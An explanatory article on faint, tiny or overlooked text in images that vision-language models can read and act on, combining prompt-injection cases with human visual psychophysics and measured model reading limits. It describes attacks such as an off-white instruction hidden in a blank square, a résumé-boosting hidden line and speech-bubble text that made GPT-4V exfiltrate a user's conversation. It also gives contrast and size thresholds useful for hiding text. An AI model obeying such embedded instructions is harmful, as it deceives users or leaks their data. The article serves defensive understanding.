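# Text in images that AI models read and people overlook

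## What is low-visibility text in an image, and why does it matter?

Low-visibility text is text in an image's pixels that a typical viewer overlooks because it is faint, tiny or lost in clutter. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and responds with text or actions, may still read it. If the text is an instruction, the model may also follow it, and the person who supplied the image won't know why the model answered as it did.

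The best-known case dates from October 14, 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, posted what looked like an empty white square. In the post, which DailyAI quotes, he presented it as an unobtrusive background for a web page. When he uploaded the square and asked GPT-4V what was written on it, the model answered that it didn't know, then mentioned a sale at a cosmetics chain. Willison (2023) explained the trick the same day in *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V*. The square contained instructions, in off-white text on a white background, to say it didn't know what the text was and to mention the sale.

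One reply to one picture shows that this can happen, but is little evidence of how often it does. Goodside's question also helped the attack, since asking what an image says prompts a model to look for text. The Decoder's *To hack GPT-4's vision, all you need is an image* describes a second demonstration from the same days, in which Daniel Feldman hid an instruction in a résumé to recommend the candidate. GPT-4V complied, but Feldman said the attack did not always work and depended on exactly where the hidden words were placed.

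Newer models have replaced GPT-4V, and instructions in images still work on some of them. In an experiment in *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), images tuned against Gemini 3.1 Pro led it to call an outside tool, which the user had not requested, in 85% of trials. A warning in the prompt cut that to 18%, while the same warning left GPT-5.5 at 46%, nearly where it had been. (These figures concern instructions in images generally, whether or not a viewer would overlook them.)

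Hidden text matters because a person's glance at the image is often the only check before the model receives it. Software that scans prompts for suspicious phrases helps little, because the phrases are not there as characters. OpenAI acknowledged this in its GPT-4V safety documentation, quoted by The Decoder, saying it had to rely on the visual system itself when words were inside an image. The consequences can be worse than a discount advert. In another demonstration that Willison collected, the security researcher Johann Rehberger used plainly visible words in a cartoon's speech bubbles to make GPT-4V send a summary of the user's private conversation to a server he controlled.

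### How a picture becomes part of the prompt

OpenAI has not published GPT-4V's inner workings, but open models show how models usually process an image, starting with resizing. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) documents that the service hosting a model often shrinks a large image before the model receives it, under rules that differ between companies.

The vision encoder, the part of the model that handles images, divides the picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its contents. This approach goes back to *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which showed that a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, could classify images well from a sequence of patches alone.

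Groups of neighbouring vectors next merge into image tokens, the units in which the language model receives the picture. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes this step for Google's open model Gemma 3. An image of 896 by 896 pixels yields a grid of 64 by 64 patches, each 14 pixels a side, or 4,096 in all. Averaging reduces the grid to 16 by 16, so 256 tokens enter the prompt, each covering a square 56 pixels across. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL merges fewer patches into each token. It starts from patches 16 pixels a side and, according to the Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), compresses each block of two by two into one token. Each token therefore covers 32 by 32 pixels, and the token count is height × width ÷ (16 × 16 × 4), which *VTCBench* (2025) calculates as 784 for an image of 896 by 896 pixels.

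Several letters of small print fit inside a square of that size. The language model therefore gets a numerical summary of the part of the picture containing a hidden word, and must recover the word from that summary rather than getting its characters one by one, as it would if someone had typed them. Models can do this because developers train them extensively for it. For example, the Qwen team collected 30 million images for optical character recognition (OCR), the reading of text in images, and synthesised roughly another 30 million in additional languages.

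The last step puts the picture into the same sequence as the user's words. The simplest version comes from Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, who introduced the open model LLaVA. Their formula is

H = W · Z

where Z holds the encoder's vectors for the image, W is a matrix whose values the model learns in training, and H is the result, a set of vectors with the same number of dimensions as the ones the language model uses for words. LLaVA then processes H and the user's question as one sequence. In training, the picture's tokens came sometimes before the question and sometimes after it, at random. Later designs are more elaborate, but the joining of the two streams has stayed; *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes Qwen3.5 as inserting visual tokens into the stream of language tokens and processing them together.

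A model processes an image as numbers, and none of the steps depends on what a person can see. An off-white letter may differ from its white background by only a few units on a colour scale that runs from 0 to 255. That difference can be too small for a viewer to notice on a screen, but it is still present in the numbers the encoder receives. Shrinking and averaging may remove this difference before the language model can use it.

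### Prompt injection and typographic attacks

Once the words in an image and the user's words are in one sequence, an instruction in the image can compete with the user's request. The model predicts its answer from the whole sequence, and nothing separates the material it should process from the instructions it should follow. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares this with an older weakness in databases, where attackers typed commands into fields meant for names or search terms. Programmers could fix that weakness with queries that prevent the database from ever treating the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent fix because they only predict the next token, and the NCSC concludes that the problem may never be fully mitigated.

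The resulting attack is called prompt injection. Someone places an instruction in content that a model was only meant to process, and the model follows that instruction instead of the user's. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in the software-security non-profit OWASP's list of risks, states that the injected content need not be visible or readable to people, as long as the model parses it.

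Willison attributes the difficulty to gullibility, and adds that developers can't simply train it away, because a model that stopped following instructions would be useless. The dilemma is real, but the prediction is a little too strong, at least for current models. Developers now train models to rank instructions from the system and the user above those in retrieved material. This training doesn't guarantee that a model will follow the ranking, and how reliably models do so varies a great deal.

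A model can also read an instruction and ignore it. In *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, Zhu (2025) wrote a plainly visible order on a photograph of a tiger and tested it on models mostly from 2023 and 2024. All of them could report the words when asked, but only the largest, including LLaVA-Next-72B, Qwen-VL-Max and GPT-4o, followed the order. Zhu attributes the difference to larger models being better at following instructions. If that is right, an ability users want in a model also exposed it to the attack.

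Typographic attacks, an older and broader category, mislead a model with words written into an image, whether visible or hidden. The term comes from work on CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) credit their co-author Alec Radford with first noticing that CLIP was learning to read, and with proposing research into the attacks after the team found that the model used text to classify images. In their example, a picture of a meerkat has "iPod" written across it eight times. CLIP gave "iPod" 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. A handwritten label on an apple also misled CLIP, and OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* notes that the attack requires only pen and paper.

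The weakness persisted beyond CLIP's first versions. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites SCAM, a benchmark in which typographic attacks on real-world images lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26%.

The two categories partly overlap. The label on the apple is a typographic attack but not a prompt injection, because it gives no instruction. An instruction in the ordinary text of an email is only a prompt injection. Goodside's square is both, and *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls this combination typographic prompt injection.

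### Three things that are easily confused with it

Low-visibility text in an image is most often confused with hidden characters in a text layer. A web page or PDF usually has a text layer, which stores machine-readable characters separately from the pixels a viewer sees. Software that extracts those characters gets white letters on a white page as easily as black ones, whatever their size. Contrast and size matter in an image because the model has only the pixels. News reports of browser attacks tend to conflate the two. Willison's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* covers an example of each: faint words in a screenshot given to the Comet browser, and ordinary page text that the Fellou browser followed as instructions.

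Results don't carry over between text and images of text, even when nobody has hidden anything. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same documents with the same planted commands, once as characters and once as page images. When the command was to add a marker, GPT-5-nano obeyed in 78% of trials with characters and in none with images, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 94% to 47%. But when the command was to replace the whole answer, Qwen3-VL-8B still obeyed in 78% of trials with images, compared with 99% with characters. The success rate of white text in a PDF's text layer is therefore poor evidence of whether faint text in a scan would work.

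Optimised pixel noise is a different technique from low-visibility text, though the resulting image can look just as harmless. The attacker uses an algorithm to adjust the pixels, each by no more than a small fixed amount, until a model gives the wrong answer. Researchers call the result an adversarial example. It contains no letters, so enlarging it and turning up the contrast reveals only noise, whereas doing the same to a picture with faint text reveals the words. The noise is also fitted to the internals of a particular model and may have little effect on another, while faint words are available to any model that can read text.

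Zhu compared faint text with computed noise on 500 photographs of cats and dogs, asking LLaVA-Next-72B to pick the breed from four options. With no attack, the model was right 91% of the time. When no colour value could change by more than 8 units out of 255, the best version of the faint text made the model choose the attacker's wrong breed in 37.6% of cases, and the best version of the noise did so in 7.8%. At 32 units, the figures were 76.6% and 12.6%. The comparison somewhat favours text, because computing noise directly on a model of that size took too much computing power, and Zhu used a smaller model and the shared vision encoder instead. Zhu also calls the text at the lowest setting really hard to notice, but this is one researcher's impression, since the experiment scored only the model's answers.

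Steganography hides data in an ordinary-looking file, for example in the last binary digit of each pixel value. The recipient uses a program to extract these digits and reassemble the message. Because the picture contains no letter shapes, a VLM can't read the message unless somebody also gives it the decoding program.

### Three ways a person can miss text

"Invisible to people" covers at least three situations, and they call for different experiments and different remedies.

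In the first case, the viewer cannot detect the text at all. Goodside's square, for example, looked blank, and staring at it longer would not have helped. The viewer could see the text only if someone changed the picture or the display, such as by stretching the contrast. To measure this limit, a researcher shows people images with and without text and asks whether anything is there.

In the second case, the viewer notices the text but cannot read it. A line of tiny type looks like a row of specks, or a pale caption looks like a smudge. Because the viewer knows something is there, they can zoom in or ask what it says. A test of reading must not require the viewer to search for the text. Vohra and Xu test models this way by printing a random code on a small label and drawing a thick red ring around it. A failure then means the model could not read the code, rather than that it never found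 it. The same design would work for people.

In the third, the viewer could easily read the text but doesn't notice it. The words may be at full contrast on a sticker, a poster or the edge of a busy screenshot while the viewer is attending to something else. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) considers this kind of setting, where body-worn cameras capture whatever writing is around them, and warns that a misled model could misdirect the wearer. Some attackers' tools deliberately produce text that people will overlook. *Not What You Asked For* describes one, SceneTAP, which uses a language model to plan wording and placement so that the added text deceives the target model but still looks natural to people.

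This last kind of miss has little to do with eyesight, and sharper screens won't prevent it. It disappears when an experimenter asks people to look for hidden text, because they are no longer the distracted users the attack relies on. The other two limits also vary, depending on the screen, the viewing distance and the viewer's eyesight. A line that is undetectable on a phone in sunlight may be legible grey text on a desktop monitor.

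## How small or faint must text be before people miss it?

A person with good eyesight who looks straight at black letters on white can usually identify them down to a height of about 5 arcminutes, a twelfth of a degree. If the letters are large, the same person can identify them down to a contrast of 1 or 2%. The two limits depend on each other, since smaller letters need more contrast. Both come from vision experiments whose subjects knew that text was there and were trying to read it. People who aren't looking for text miss letters well above both limits.

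### How large the letters look

Vision scientists measure print by visual angle, the angle a letter takes up at the eye, because its image on the retina shrinks as the reader moves away. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Resolution Deficits Drive Simulator Sickness and Compromise Reading Performance in Virtual Environments*, give the formula as

θ = 2 arctan(h / 2d)

where h is the height of the letter and d is the viewing distance. For anything as small as print, the angle in degrees is almost exactly 57.3 × h / d, the shortcut that Legge and Bigelow (2011) use in *Does print size matter for reading?* One degree contains 60 arcminutes.

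A person with 20/20 vision, the standard for normal eyesight, can just identify a letter 5 arcminutes tall. Many young adults do better. In one of the main experiments on faint text, *Psychophysics of Reading-V. The Role of Contrast in Normal Vision* (Legge, Rubin and Luebker, 1987), the subjects had an average acuity of 20/15, which corresponds to letters just under 4 arcminutes tall.

Suppose someone views an image containing capitals 5 pixels tall from 60 cm away, on a monitor with 96 pixels per inch. Each pixel is 25.4 ÷ 96 = 0.265 mm, so a capital is 1.32 mm tall and spans 57.3 × 1.32 ÷ 600 = 0.126 degrees, or about 7.6 arcminutes. That is about 1.5 times the 5-arcminute limit for normal eyesight, so a viewer with normal eyesight could identify the capitals if the contrast was high. Lower-case letters such as "x" are about 70% as tall as capitals in many fonts, so they would span about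 5.3 arcminutes, close to the limit.

Five pixels also leave little room to draw a letter. Legge and Cheung (2004), in *Psychophysics of Reading*, put the minimum at a grid of about 4 by 4 samples for tiny letters near the acuity limit. *Unresolvable Pixels Contribute to Character Legibility* cites a critical density, based on reading speed, of 6.6 samples per letter height for somewhat larger characters of a quarter of a degree. A 5-pixel capital is therefore probably recognisable but too coarse for comfortable reading.

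People can identify letters that are too small to read quickly. The critical print size is the smallest size at which a person reads at full speed, and speed drops sharply below it. Legge and Bigelow settle on an x-height (the height of a lower-case "x") of 0.2 degrees, or 12 arcminutes, with most estimates between 9 and 18. On the monitor in the example, 12 arcminutes is about 8 pixels. Wang and colleagues give a typical value of about 6 arcminutes for young adults. Studies differ in how close to full speed a reader must stay, from 80% to 100%, which may explain part of the gap. The lower-case letters in the example are smaller than both values, so they would be slow to read, and a viewer with no reason to care about a row of tiny marks may not try.

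Viewing conditions can easily reverse the result. If the viewer leans in to 30 cm, the capitals double to about 15 arcminutes. If a phone with 460 pixels to the inch shows the same picture pixel for pixel at that distance, they shrink to about 3.2 arcminutes, too small for most people to read. They shrink further if a program scales the picture down to fit its window. Judging whether a person will be able to read the text therefore requires knowing the screen and the viewing distance as well as the text's size in pixels.

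### How faint the letters are

Weber contrast is the usual measure for letters. For dark text on a lighter background it is

C = (L_background − L_text) / L_background

where L is luminance, roughly the amount of light that reaches the eye, weighted by how bright it looks. The numbers in an image file are not luminances, because screens don't turn them into light in direct proportion. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes the web's accessibility guidelines, gives the conversion in *MathML version of the relative luminance definition*. Each colour value is first divided by 255 to give v. The linear value is then v / 12.92 if v is at most 0.04045, and ((v + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4 otherwise. Relative luminance, from 0 for black to 1 for white, is

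L = 0.2126 R + 0.7152 G + 0.0722 B

with the linear values of red, green and blue. In a grey all three are equal, so L is simply that value.

Web designers use a different measure, the contrast ratio, which W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)* defines as

(L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05)

where L1 belongs to the lighter colour and L2 to the darker. The 0.05 stands for stray light on the screen. Ordinary text should reach at least 4.5:1.

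Off-white text with all three colour values at 250 has a luminance of 0.956. On a white background of 255, its Weber contrast is 1 − 0.956, or about 4.4%, and its contrast ratio is 1.05 / 1.006, or about 1.04:1. Near-black text at 5 has a luminance of 0.0015, so its contrast ratio on a black background is 0.0515 / 0.05, or about 1.03:1. Both ratios are barely above 1:1, the ratio of two identical colours.

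Many reading experiments use a third measure, Michelson contrast, which divides the difference between the two luminances by their sum. The table compares the measures because the same contrast can be reported as 2% in one paper and 4% in another.

| Text on background | Weber contrast | Michelson contrast | Contrast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black on white | 100% | 100% | 21:1 |
| RGB 118 on white | 82% | 69% | 4.54:1 |
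| RGB 233 on white | 19% | 10% | 1.21:1 |
| RGB 250 on white | 4.4% | 2.2% | 1.04:1 |
| RGB 5 on black | undefined | 100% | 1.03:1 |

The last row looks absurd because a perfectly black background has zero luminance. Weber contrast is undefined there because it divides by the background luminance, and Michelson contrast is at its maximum even for text that is almost black. Only the contrast ratio gives a plausible value, because it allows for stray light.

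Text doesn't disappear as soon as its contrast falls below 4.5:1. W3C got that figure by taking 3:1, the minimum that older display standards recommend for people with normal vision, and multiplying it by 1.5 to allow for the loss of contrast sensitivity that goes with 20/40 vision, which is typical at around age 80. The guideline also exempts text designed to be invisible or hard for all viewers to discern, so an attacker's off-white instruction doesn't violate it.

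### What people can read at low contrast

Legge and colleagues measured how contrast affects reading speed. Subjects in a dark room read aloud lines of text that drifted across a bright monitor, and the experimenter raised the speed until they made mistakes. With characters spaced one degree apart, a little more than twice the size of newsprint, two subjects read close to 300 words a minute at a Michelson contrast of 96% and nearly 200 at 10%. Speed fell steeply only below 10%, to about 30 words a minute near 2%.

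Text at 10% contrast is about as faint as RGB 233 on white, a contrast ratio of 1.21:1, and people read it at two-thirds of their normal speed. Text at 2% contrast is slightly fainter than RGB 250 on white, and both subjects could still read it, at roughly one word every two seconds.

Off-white text of this kind is not strictly invisible. Legge and Cheung put the threshold for recognising letters at between 1 and 2% under good conditions, and Pelli and Bex (2013), in *Measuring contrast sensitivity*, note that Fechner reported in 1860 a threshold of 1% for a wide range of targets. Letters in RGB 250 on white have a Weber contrast of 4.4%, which is above these thresholds. A viewer with good eyes and a clean screen who looks in the right place may well see them if they are large. More often nobody looks, and nearly white letters on white give a viewer little reason to.

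Low contrast slows reading much more when the text is small. When Legge and colleagues cut the character spacing to a quarter of a degree, both subjects still read at close to 300 words a minute at full contrast. At 10% contrast, one slowed to about a quarter of that speed and the other couldn't read at all.

They also asked three people to name single letters, and found that the smallest readable letter grew as contrast fell, in proportion to contrast raised to the power −0.46. At a quarter of the contrast, letters must be nearly twice as tall to be readable. For someone with 20/15 vision at full contrast, this rule puts the smallest readable letter in RGB 250 on white at around 21 arcminutes, which is a capital about 14 pixels tall on the 96-dpi monitor at 60 cm. That figure is a rough guide, because the line fitted the measurements only fairly well. Still, the 5-pixel capitals of the earlier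 example, which people could read in black, would be far too small to read in RGB 250.

The contrast sensitivity function explains why small, faint text is hard to read. Researchers measure it by finding the lowest contrast at which a person can detect stripes of each width. Sensitivity is the reciprocal of that contrast. It is highest for stripes of medium width and falls steeply for fine ones. According to Legge and colleagues, reading relies mainly on detail between one and two cycles per character, where a cycle is one dark stripe and one light one. That means one to two cycles per degree for characters one degree wide, and four to eight for characters a quarter of a degree wide, where the eye needs more contrast.

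To test the explanation, they plotted a similar curve for reading, based on the contrast each reader needed to reach 35 words a minute. Readers needed the least contrast, about 2%, for one-degree characters. After they lined up the peaks and allowed for the detail that letters require, the reading curve matched the stripe curve very well for one observer and fairly well for another. The general account has held up, although part of it is in dispute. Legge and Bigelow describe an experiment in which Oruç and Landy added enough visual noise to flatten the sensitivity curve. If the curve were the reason people rely on relatively coarser features for small letters, they should have stopped doing so, but they didn't.

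People can notice text that is too faint to read. Legge and colleagues report that Ginsburg found in 1978 that small letters needed substantially more contrast to be identified than to be detected. At contrast levels in between, a viewer sees a faint smudge and may take it for a compression artefact or dirt on the screen.

### Crowding, texture and colour

Nearby detail can make a letter unreadable even when it is large and dark enough to read on its own. This effect, called crowding, makes a word harder to read between other words or icons than on a blank page. *Word Mode* tested four people with macular disease, which damages the centre of the retina. At about 20 arcminutes, the smallest size at which they could read both words shown without neighbours and words in sentences, they read the words without neighbours 7.1 times faster. The size of that effect won't carry over to healthy readers,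 because people with macular disease often have to read with the edge of their vision, where crowding is much stronger.

Healthy viewers also rely on the edge of their vision for everything they aren't looking at. Chung, Mansfield and Legge (1998), in *Psychophysics of reading. XVIII. The effect of print size on reading speed*, measured a critical print size of 0.16 degrees at the centre of gaze and 2.22 degrees at a point 20 degrees away, almost 14 times larger. Even at the larger size, top speed fell from 807 words a minute to 135. On a monitor at 60 cm, 20 degrees is about 22 cm, so someone reading the left half of a wide screen has little chance of reading small print near the right edge without moving their eyes. (In long inspection tasks people also miss targets through lapses of attention.)

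Texture also hides text, because faint letters on gravel or foliage have to stand out from variation that a plain white background doesn't have. Legge and colleagues cite studies showing that the smallest noticeable difference in contrast typically rises with the contrast already present, raised to the power 0.6. A texture with ten times the contrast would then require about four times the difference. Those studies compared a pattern with a stronger copy of itself, so the figure is only a rough guide for letters on a photograph. The coarseness of the texture matters too. Legge and Bigelow report that when letters were one degree in size, noise interfered most at about three cycles per letter. A texture with much finer or coarser detail hides the same letters less well.

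A single contrast figure can't fully describe text on a photograph, because the background changes from one pixel to the next. A caption can have high contrast against the sky and almost none against a cloud. W3C lists background images that contrast too little with the text in front of them as a common failure.

Text that differs from its background in colour but not in luminance is easier to see than contrast formulas suggest. Red letters on a green background of equal luminance have a contrast ratio of 1:1, yet most people read them easily. In *Psychophysics of reading. XI. Comparing color contrast and luminance contrast*, Legge, Parish and colleagues (1990) tested eight people with normal vision and ten with low vision on mixtures of red and green. According to the abstract, the people with normal vision read more than 300 words a minute with strong colour contrast, as fast as with strong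 luminance contrast. In *Arabic Reading Performance With a Chromatic Acuity Chart*, Alabdulkader, Almustanyir and colleagues (2025) found a slightly higher maximum reading speed for red on green than for black on white.

Both results concern strong colours. Pale yellow text on white differs only slightly from its background in both colour and luminance, and can be very hard to see. People with red-green colour blindness may miss letters that are obvious to everyone else. The eye also resolves colour less finely than light and dark, so colour contrast helps least with small letters.

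### Screens and eyesight

Glare adds the same amount of light to the text and the background, so the difference between them stays the same but becomes smaller relative to the background's brightness. Off-white text on white still keeps much of its contrast. If a screen reflects half as much light as its white pixels emit, the Weber contrast of RGB 250 text falls from 4.4% to 2.9%.

Near-black text loses contrast much more easily. Its background gives off almost no light, so the contrast depends on the screen's black level, which is the light it gives off when it shows black. On a monitor whose black is a thousandth as bright as its white, RGB 5 has a Weber contrast of about 150% in a completely dark room. The stray light that the W3C formula assumes reduces this to 3%, and the stronger reflection in the last paragraph reduces it to 0.3%, which nobody would see. Even at 150%, the text is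 extremely dim, and Legge and Cheung note that low illumination makes people less tolerant of poor contrast. Some screens also show the darkest few levels as the same black, which can make the text invisible.

Programs usually smooth the edges of letters by giving partly covered pixels an intermediate colour, and W3C warns that thin fonts can come out much fainter than the colour the designer chose. A stroke in RGB 250 that covers only half a pixel might end up two or three units from white instead of five. Small print therefore has at most the contrast of its specified colour.

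Viewers differ at least as much as screens do. Clinics often report contrast sensitivity as a logarithm. *Assessing the impact of glazing and window shade systems on view clarity* gives the scale as 2.0 for normal sensitivity, 1.5 or less for impairment and 1.0 or less for disability, which correspond to contrast thresholds of 1%, about 3% and 10%. The usual chart, the Pelli-Robson, has letters 4.8 cm tall, viewed from one metre, according to *Measuring the Contrast Sensitivity Function in Non-Neovascular and Neovascular Age-Related Macular Degeneration*. Someone who scores 1.0 or less could not see RGB 250 on white at any size the chart tests. Because the letters are so large, even a good score is weak evidence that someone can read tiny print.

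Older people can have more trouble than young adults with faint text even when their contrast sensitivity is similar. In *Effects of Aging, Word Frequency, and Text Stimulus Quality on Reading*, lower text contrast impaired older readers more than young adults, although the two groups' average contrast sensitivity in the first experiment was almost the same (1.94 for the older group and 1.97 for the young group). People with eye disease start to have trouble reading at contrasts that hardly affect others. *Impact of Glaucomatous Ganglion Cell Damage on Central Visual Function* describes people with glaucoma who read markedly more slowly than others their age as contrast fell from 100% to 20%. Legge (2016), in *Reading Digital with Low Vision*, advises that readers with low vision usually need magnification and often need high contrast. They may miss a pale grey caption even if its author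 never meant to hide it.

Even detailed eye tests don't predict very well what a particular person will miss. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (Chen, 2026) used published measurements of 56 people with low vision to compare the smallest letters each could identify on an eye chart with the smallest sentences each could read. The two differed by about one and a half chart lines on average, or 40% in letter size. Chen also tested whether a VLM could stand in for these readers, giving Gemini-3.8-Flash, Claude-Opus-5.5 and GPT-6-Sol each person's acuity, contrast sensitivity and diagnosis. None of the models predicted a person's reading limit better than a rule that used the person's acuity as the prediction. Asking a current model to imagine poor eyesight is therefore an unreliable way to find out whether a person would miss a line of text.

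## How small or faint must text be before a model cannot read it?

Current vision-language models can usually read clean black capitals as small as 4 to 6 pixels tall. That height applies to the image the model receives, and services often shrink large images first. For an original image 8,000 pixels wide, the limit at default settings is therefore 12 pixels or more for every current model that has been measured.

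Most models in one 2025 experiment could read text that differed from its background by only 5 units out of 255. The experiment didn't test fainter text, so the minimum contrast these models need is unknown.

### An eye exam for seven models

The best measurements of size come from Vohra and Xu, who in 2026 gave seven models a test much like an optician's letter chart. Each image contained one random five-character code in black on a small white label, on a plain grey canvas. The characters came from a set of 22 that left out look-alikes such as O and 0. A model had to return all five correctly and couldn't guess them from context, as it might guess a word.

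The codes came in ten cap heights from 4 to 128 pixels, on four canvases from 1024 by 768 to 8000 by 6000. Vohra and Xu used 20 codes for each combination of height and canvas, so they tested each model on 800 images at each setting. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of codes read correctly at each height and defined the readable size as the height where the curve crosses 50%.

| Model and setting | 1024 wide | 2048 wide | 4096 wide | 8000 wide |
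|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, default | 4.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, default | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, high (same as default) | 4.8 | 4.9 | 8.2 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high (same as default) | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna, default | 4 to 6 | 4.2 | 4 to 6 | rejected |
| GPT-6 Luna, high | 4.1 | 5.0 | 10.2 | 17.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, default | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4 to 6 | rejected |
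| GPT-6.1 Sol, high | 4.2 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, default | 5.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

All sizes are cap heights in pixels of the original image. On the smallest canvas, every model needed 6 pixels or less to read half the codes. On the largest, Sonnet needed 12.0 pixels, nearly three times the 4.2 it needed on the smallest, and most of the other models needed more than 12.0. At Gemini's highest setting, which is not in the table, both Gemini models needed only 10.8 pixels on that canvas. OpenAI's default setting rejected the largest canvas.

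The decimals are more precise than the test justifies. Many models went from reading few codes at one height to reading nearly all at the next, so the exact crossing point depends partly on the fitting method. Three of the results for OpenAI's models appear as a range because those models also misread some large text, which an S-shaped curve can't fit.

When the text that reached a model was less than half its readable size, no model read any code correctly. The models mostly reported that the code was unreadable rather than inventing one.

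### How each service resizes an image

Readable size grows mostly because of rules that the services apply before the model receives the image. The companies publish many of these rules, and Vohra and Xu checked them against the token counts each service reported.

For Claude, Anthropic's *Vision* gives the number of tokens in an image as

⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up, so that each token covers 28 by 28 pixels. Claude 4.7 and later models take up to 4,784 tokens and 2,576 pixels on the long side. For older models both limits are 1,568.

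The service chooses the largest size that satisfies both limits. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, the token limit determines that size for nearly all photos and screenshots, and the service can shrink an image to meet it even when neither side is too long. An A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch measures 1075 by 1520 pixels, or 39 × 55 = 2,145 tokens, so an older Claude model receives it at 924 by 1307. If a developer returns an oversized screenshot through Claude's computer-use tools, the service rejects it instead of shrinking it.

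Google's *Media resolution* lists four levels for Gemini 3 and 4, with about 280, 560, 1,120 (the default) or 2,240 tokens per image, but it doesn't give the number of pixels per token. Vohra and Xu found that at the high level, a 4:3 image became a grid of 38 by 28 tokens, whether it was small or huge.

A token from a large image therefore covers more of the original, and the results suggest that it also carries more detail. Gemini 3.8 Flash could read letters as small as 0.15 of a token tall on the smallest canvas and 0.06 of a token tall on the largest. Vohra and Xu concluded from the sizes it could read that, at the high level, Flash behaves as if the service shrinks a large image to a long side of 2,300 to 2,600 pixels. That may be an overestimate, because the calculation starts from a readable size very close to that of the smallest text tested.

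OpenAI divides images into patches of 32 by 32 pixels and accepts at most 30,000 patches per image after any resizing. At the default setting, it either sends an image to GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol at full size or rejects it. The high setting shrinks the image to 2,500 patches. In an example for GPT-5.6 from OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, a 6000 by 6000 image has 35,344 patches, so the service rejects it at original detail but shrinks and accepts it at high detail.

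OpenAI's *Images and vision* lists much tighter limits for GPT-5.5 and earlier models. For GPT-4o at high detail, the service fitted an image into a 2048-pixel square and then reduced its short side to 768 pixels. For GPT-5.5, the service by default shrank images that exceeded 10,000 patches or 6,000 pixels on the long side.

Qwen3.8-27B gets the most pixels from a very large image. Its host shrinks an image only if the image would take more than 16,384 tokens, and each token covers 32 by 32 pixels. *Qwen3.8 27B Vision* describes 16-pixel patches grouped two by two, as in the earlier Qwen3-VL.

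The table applies these rules to an image of 8000 by 6000 pixels containing a capital letter 12 pixels tall.

| Model | Limit | Width received | Height of the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 and later | 4,784 tokens | 2,212 | 3.3 |
| Earlier Claude models | 1,568 tokens | about 1,270 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 1,120 tokens | 2,300 to 2,600 (estimate) | 3.5 to 3.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, default | 30,000 patches | rejected | none |
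| GPT-6.1 Sol, high | 2,500 patches | 1,824 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o, high | short side of 768 pixels | 1,024 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16,384 tokens | about 4,700 | 7.1 |

These differences matter when reading older experiments. If GPT-4o missed small print in a large photograph in 2024, the print may have been illegible in the image it received. GPT-4o received a 4000 by 3000 pixel photograph at 1024 by 768, while GPT-6.1 Sol receives it at full size by default. Older Claude models receive even an ordinary 1920 by 1080 screenshot at 1456 by 819, which shrinks a 5-pixel capital letter to 3.8 pixels. Current Claude models receive that screenshot at full size.

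### How much of the limit is due to shrinking

If shrinking were the whole explanation, a model's readable size would be constant when measured in the pixels the model receives. This is roughly true for Claude. Under Anthropic's rule, the readable size is 4.0 to 4.8 received pixels for Haiku on all four canvases, and 3.3 to 4.4 for Sonnet.

Vohra and Xu also tested this more directly by giving Haiku and Sonnet the same images at the older, smaller limit. On the largest canvas, the newer limit preserves 1.74 times as many pixels along each side, so the readable size should have been 1.74 times as large under the older limit. It was 1.73 times as large for Haiku and 1.78 times for Sonnet. The explanation fits less well on the 4096-pixel canvas, where the ratio was about 1.55 for both models.

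It fits Qwen even less well. Qwen's host doesn't resize the three smaller canvases, yet the smallest text the model could read rose from 5.4 pixels on the smallest canvas to 9.0 on the largest of the three. Those two canvases produce 768 and 12,288 image tokens, so the model may have more trouble using the few tokens that contain the code when thousands of others surround them.

Cropping undoes much of the loss. If a program cuts an 8000-pixel-wide image into a three-by-three grid of slightly overlapping tiles, Claude receives a 12-pixel capital letter that is 8 or 9 pixels tall instead of 3.3, well above Claude's limit. An agent that zooms in can therefore read text that the same model would miss when given only the whole image.

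Vohra and Xu tested tiles on 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in real photographs. Tiles raised Sonnet's accuracy from 72.4% to 83.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 68.1% to 80.5%. GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 83.7%, largely because tiles avoided rejections. Another method first asked the model which region it needed, then sent that region at higher resolution. On most models, it did about as well as tiles with about 40% of the image tokens.

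Tiles also raised Sonnet's accuracy by 5.3 points on photographs that Claude already received at full size, so undoing the shrinking was only part of the benefit. Tiles may have helped with these photographs because a small object fills more of a tile than of a whole scene. The questions were mostly about objects rather than print, so we can infer little from the percentages about how often zooming would reveal a hidden line of text.

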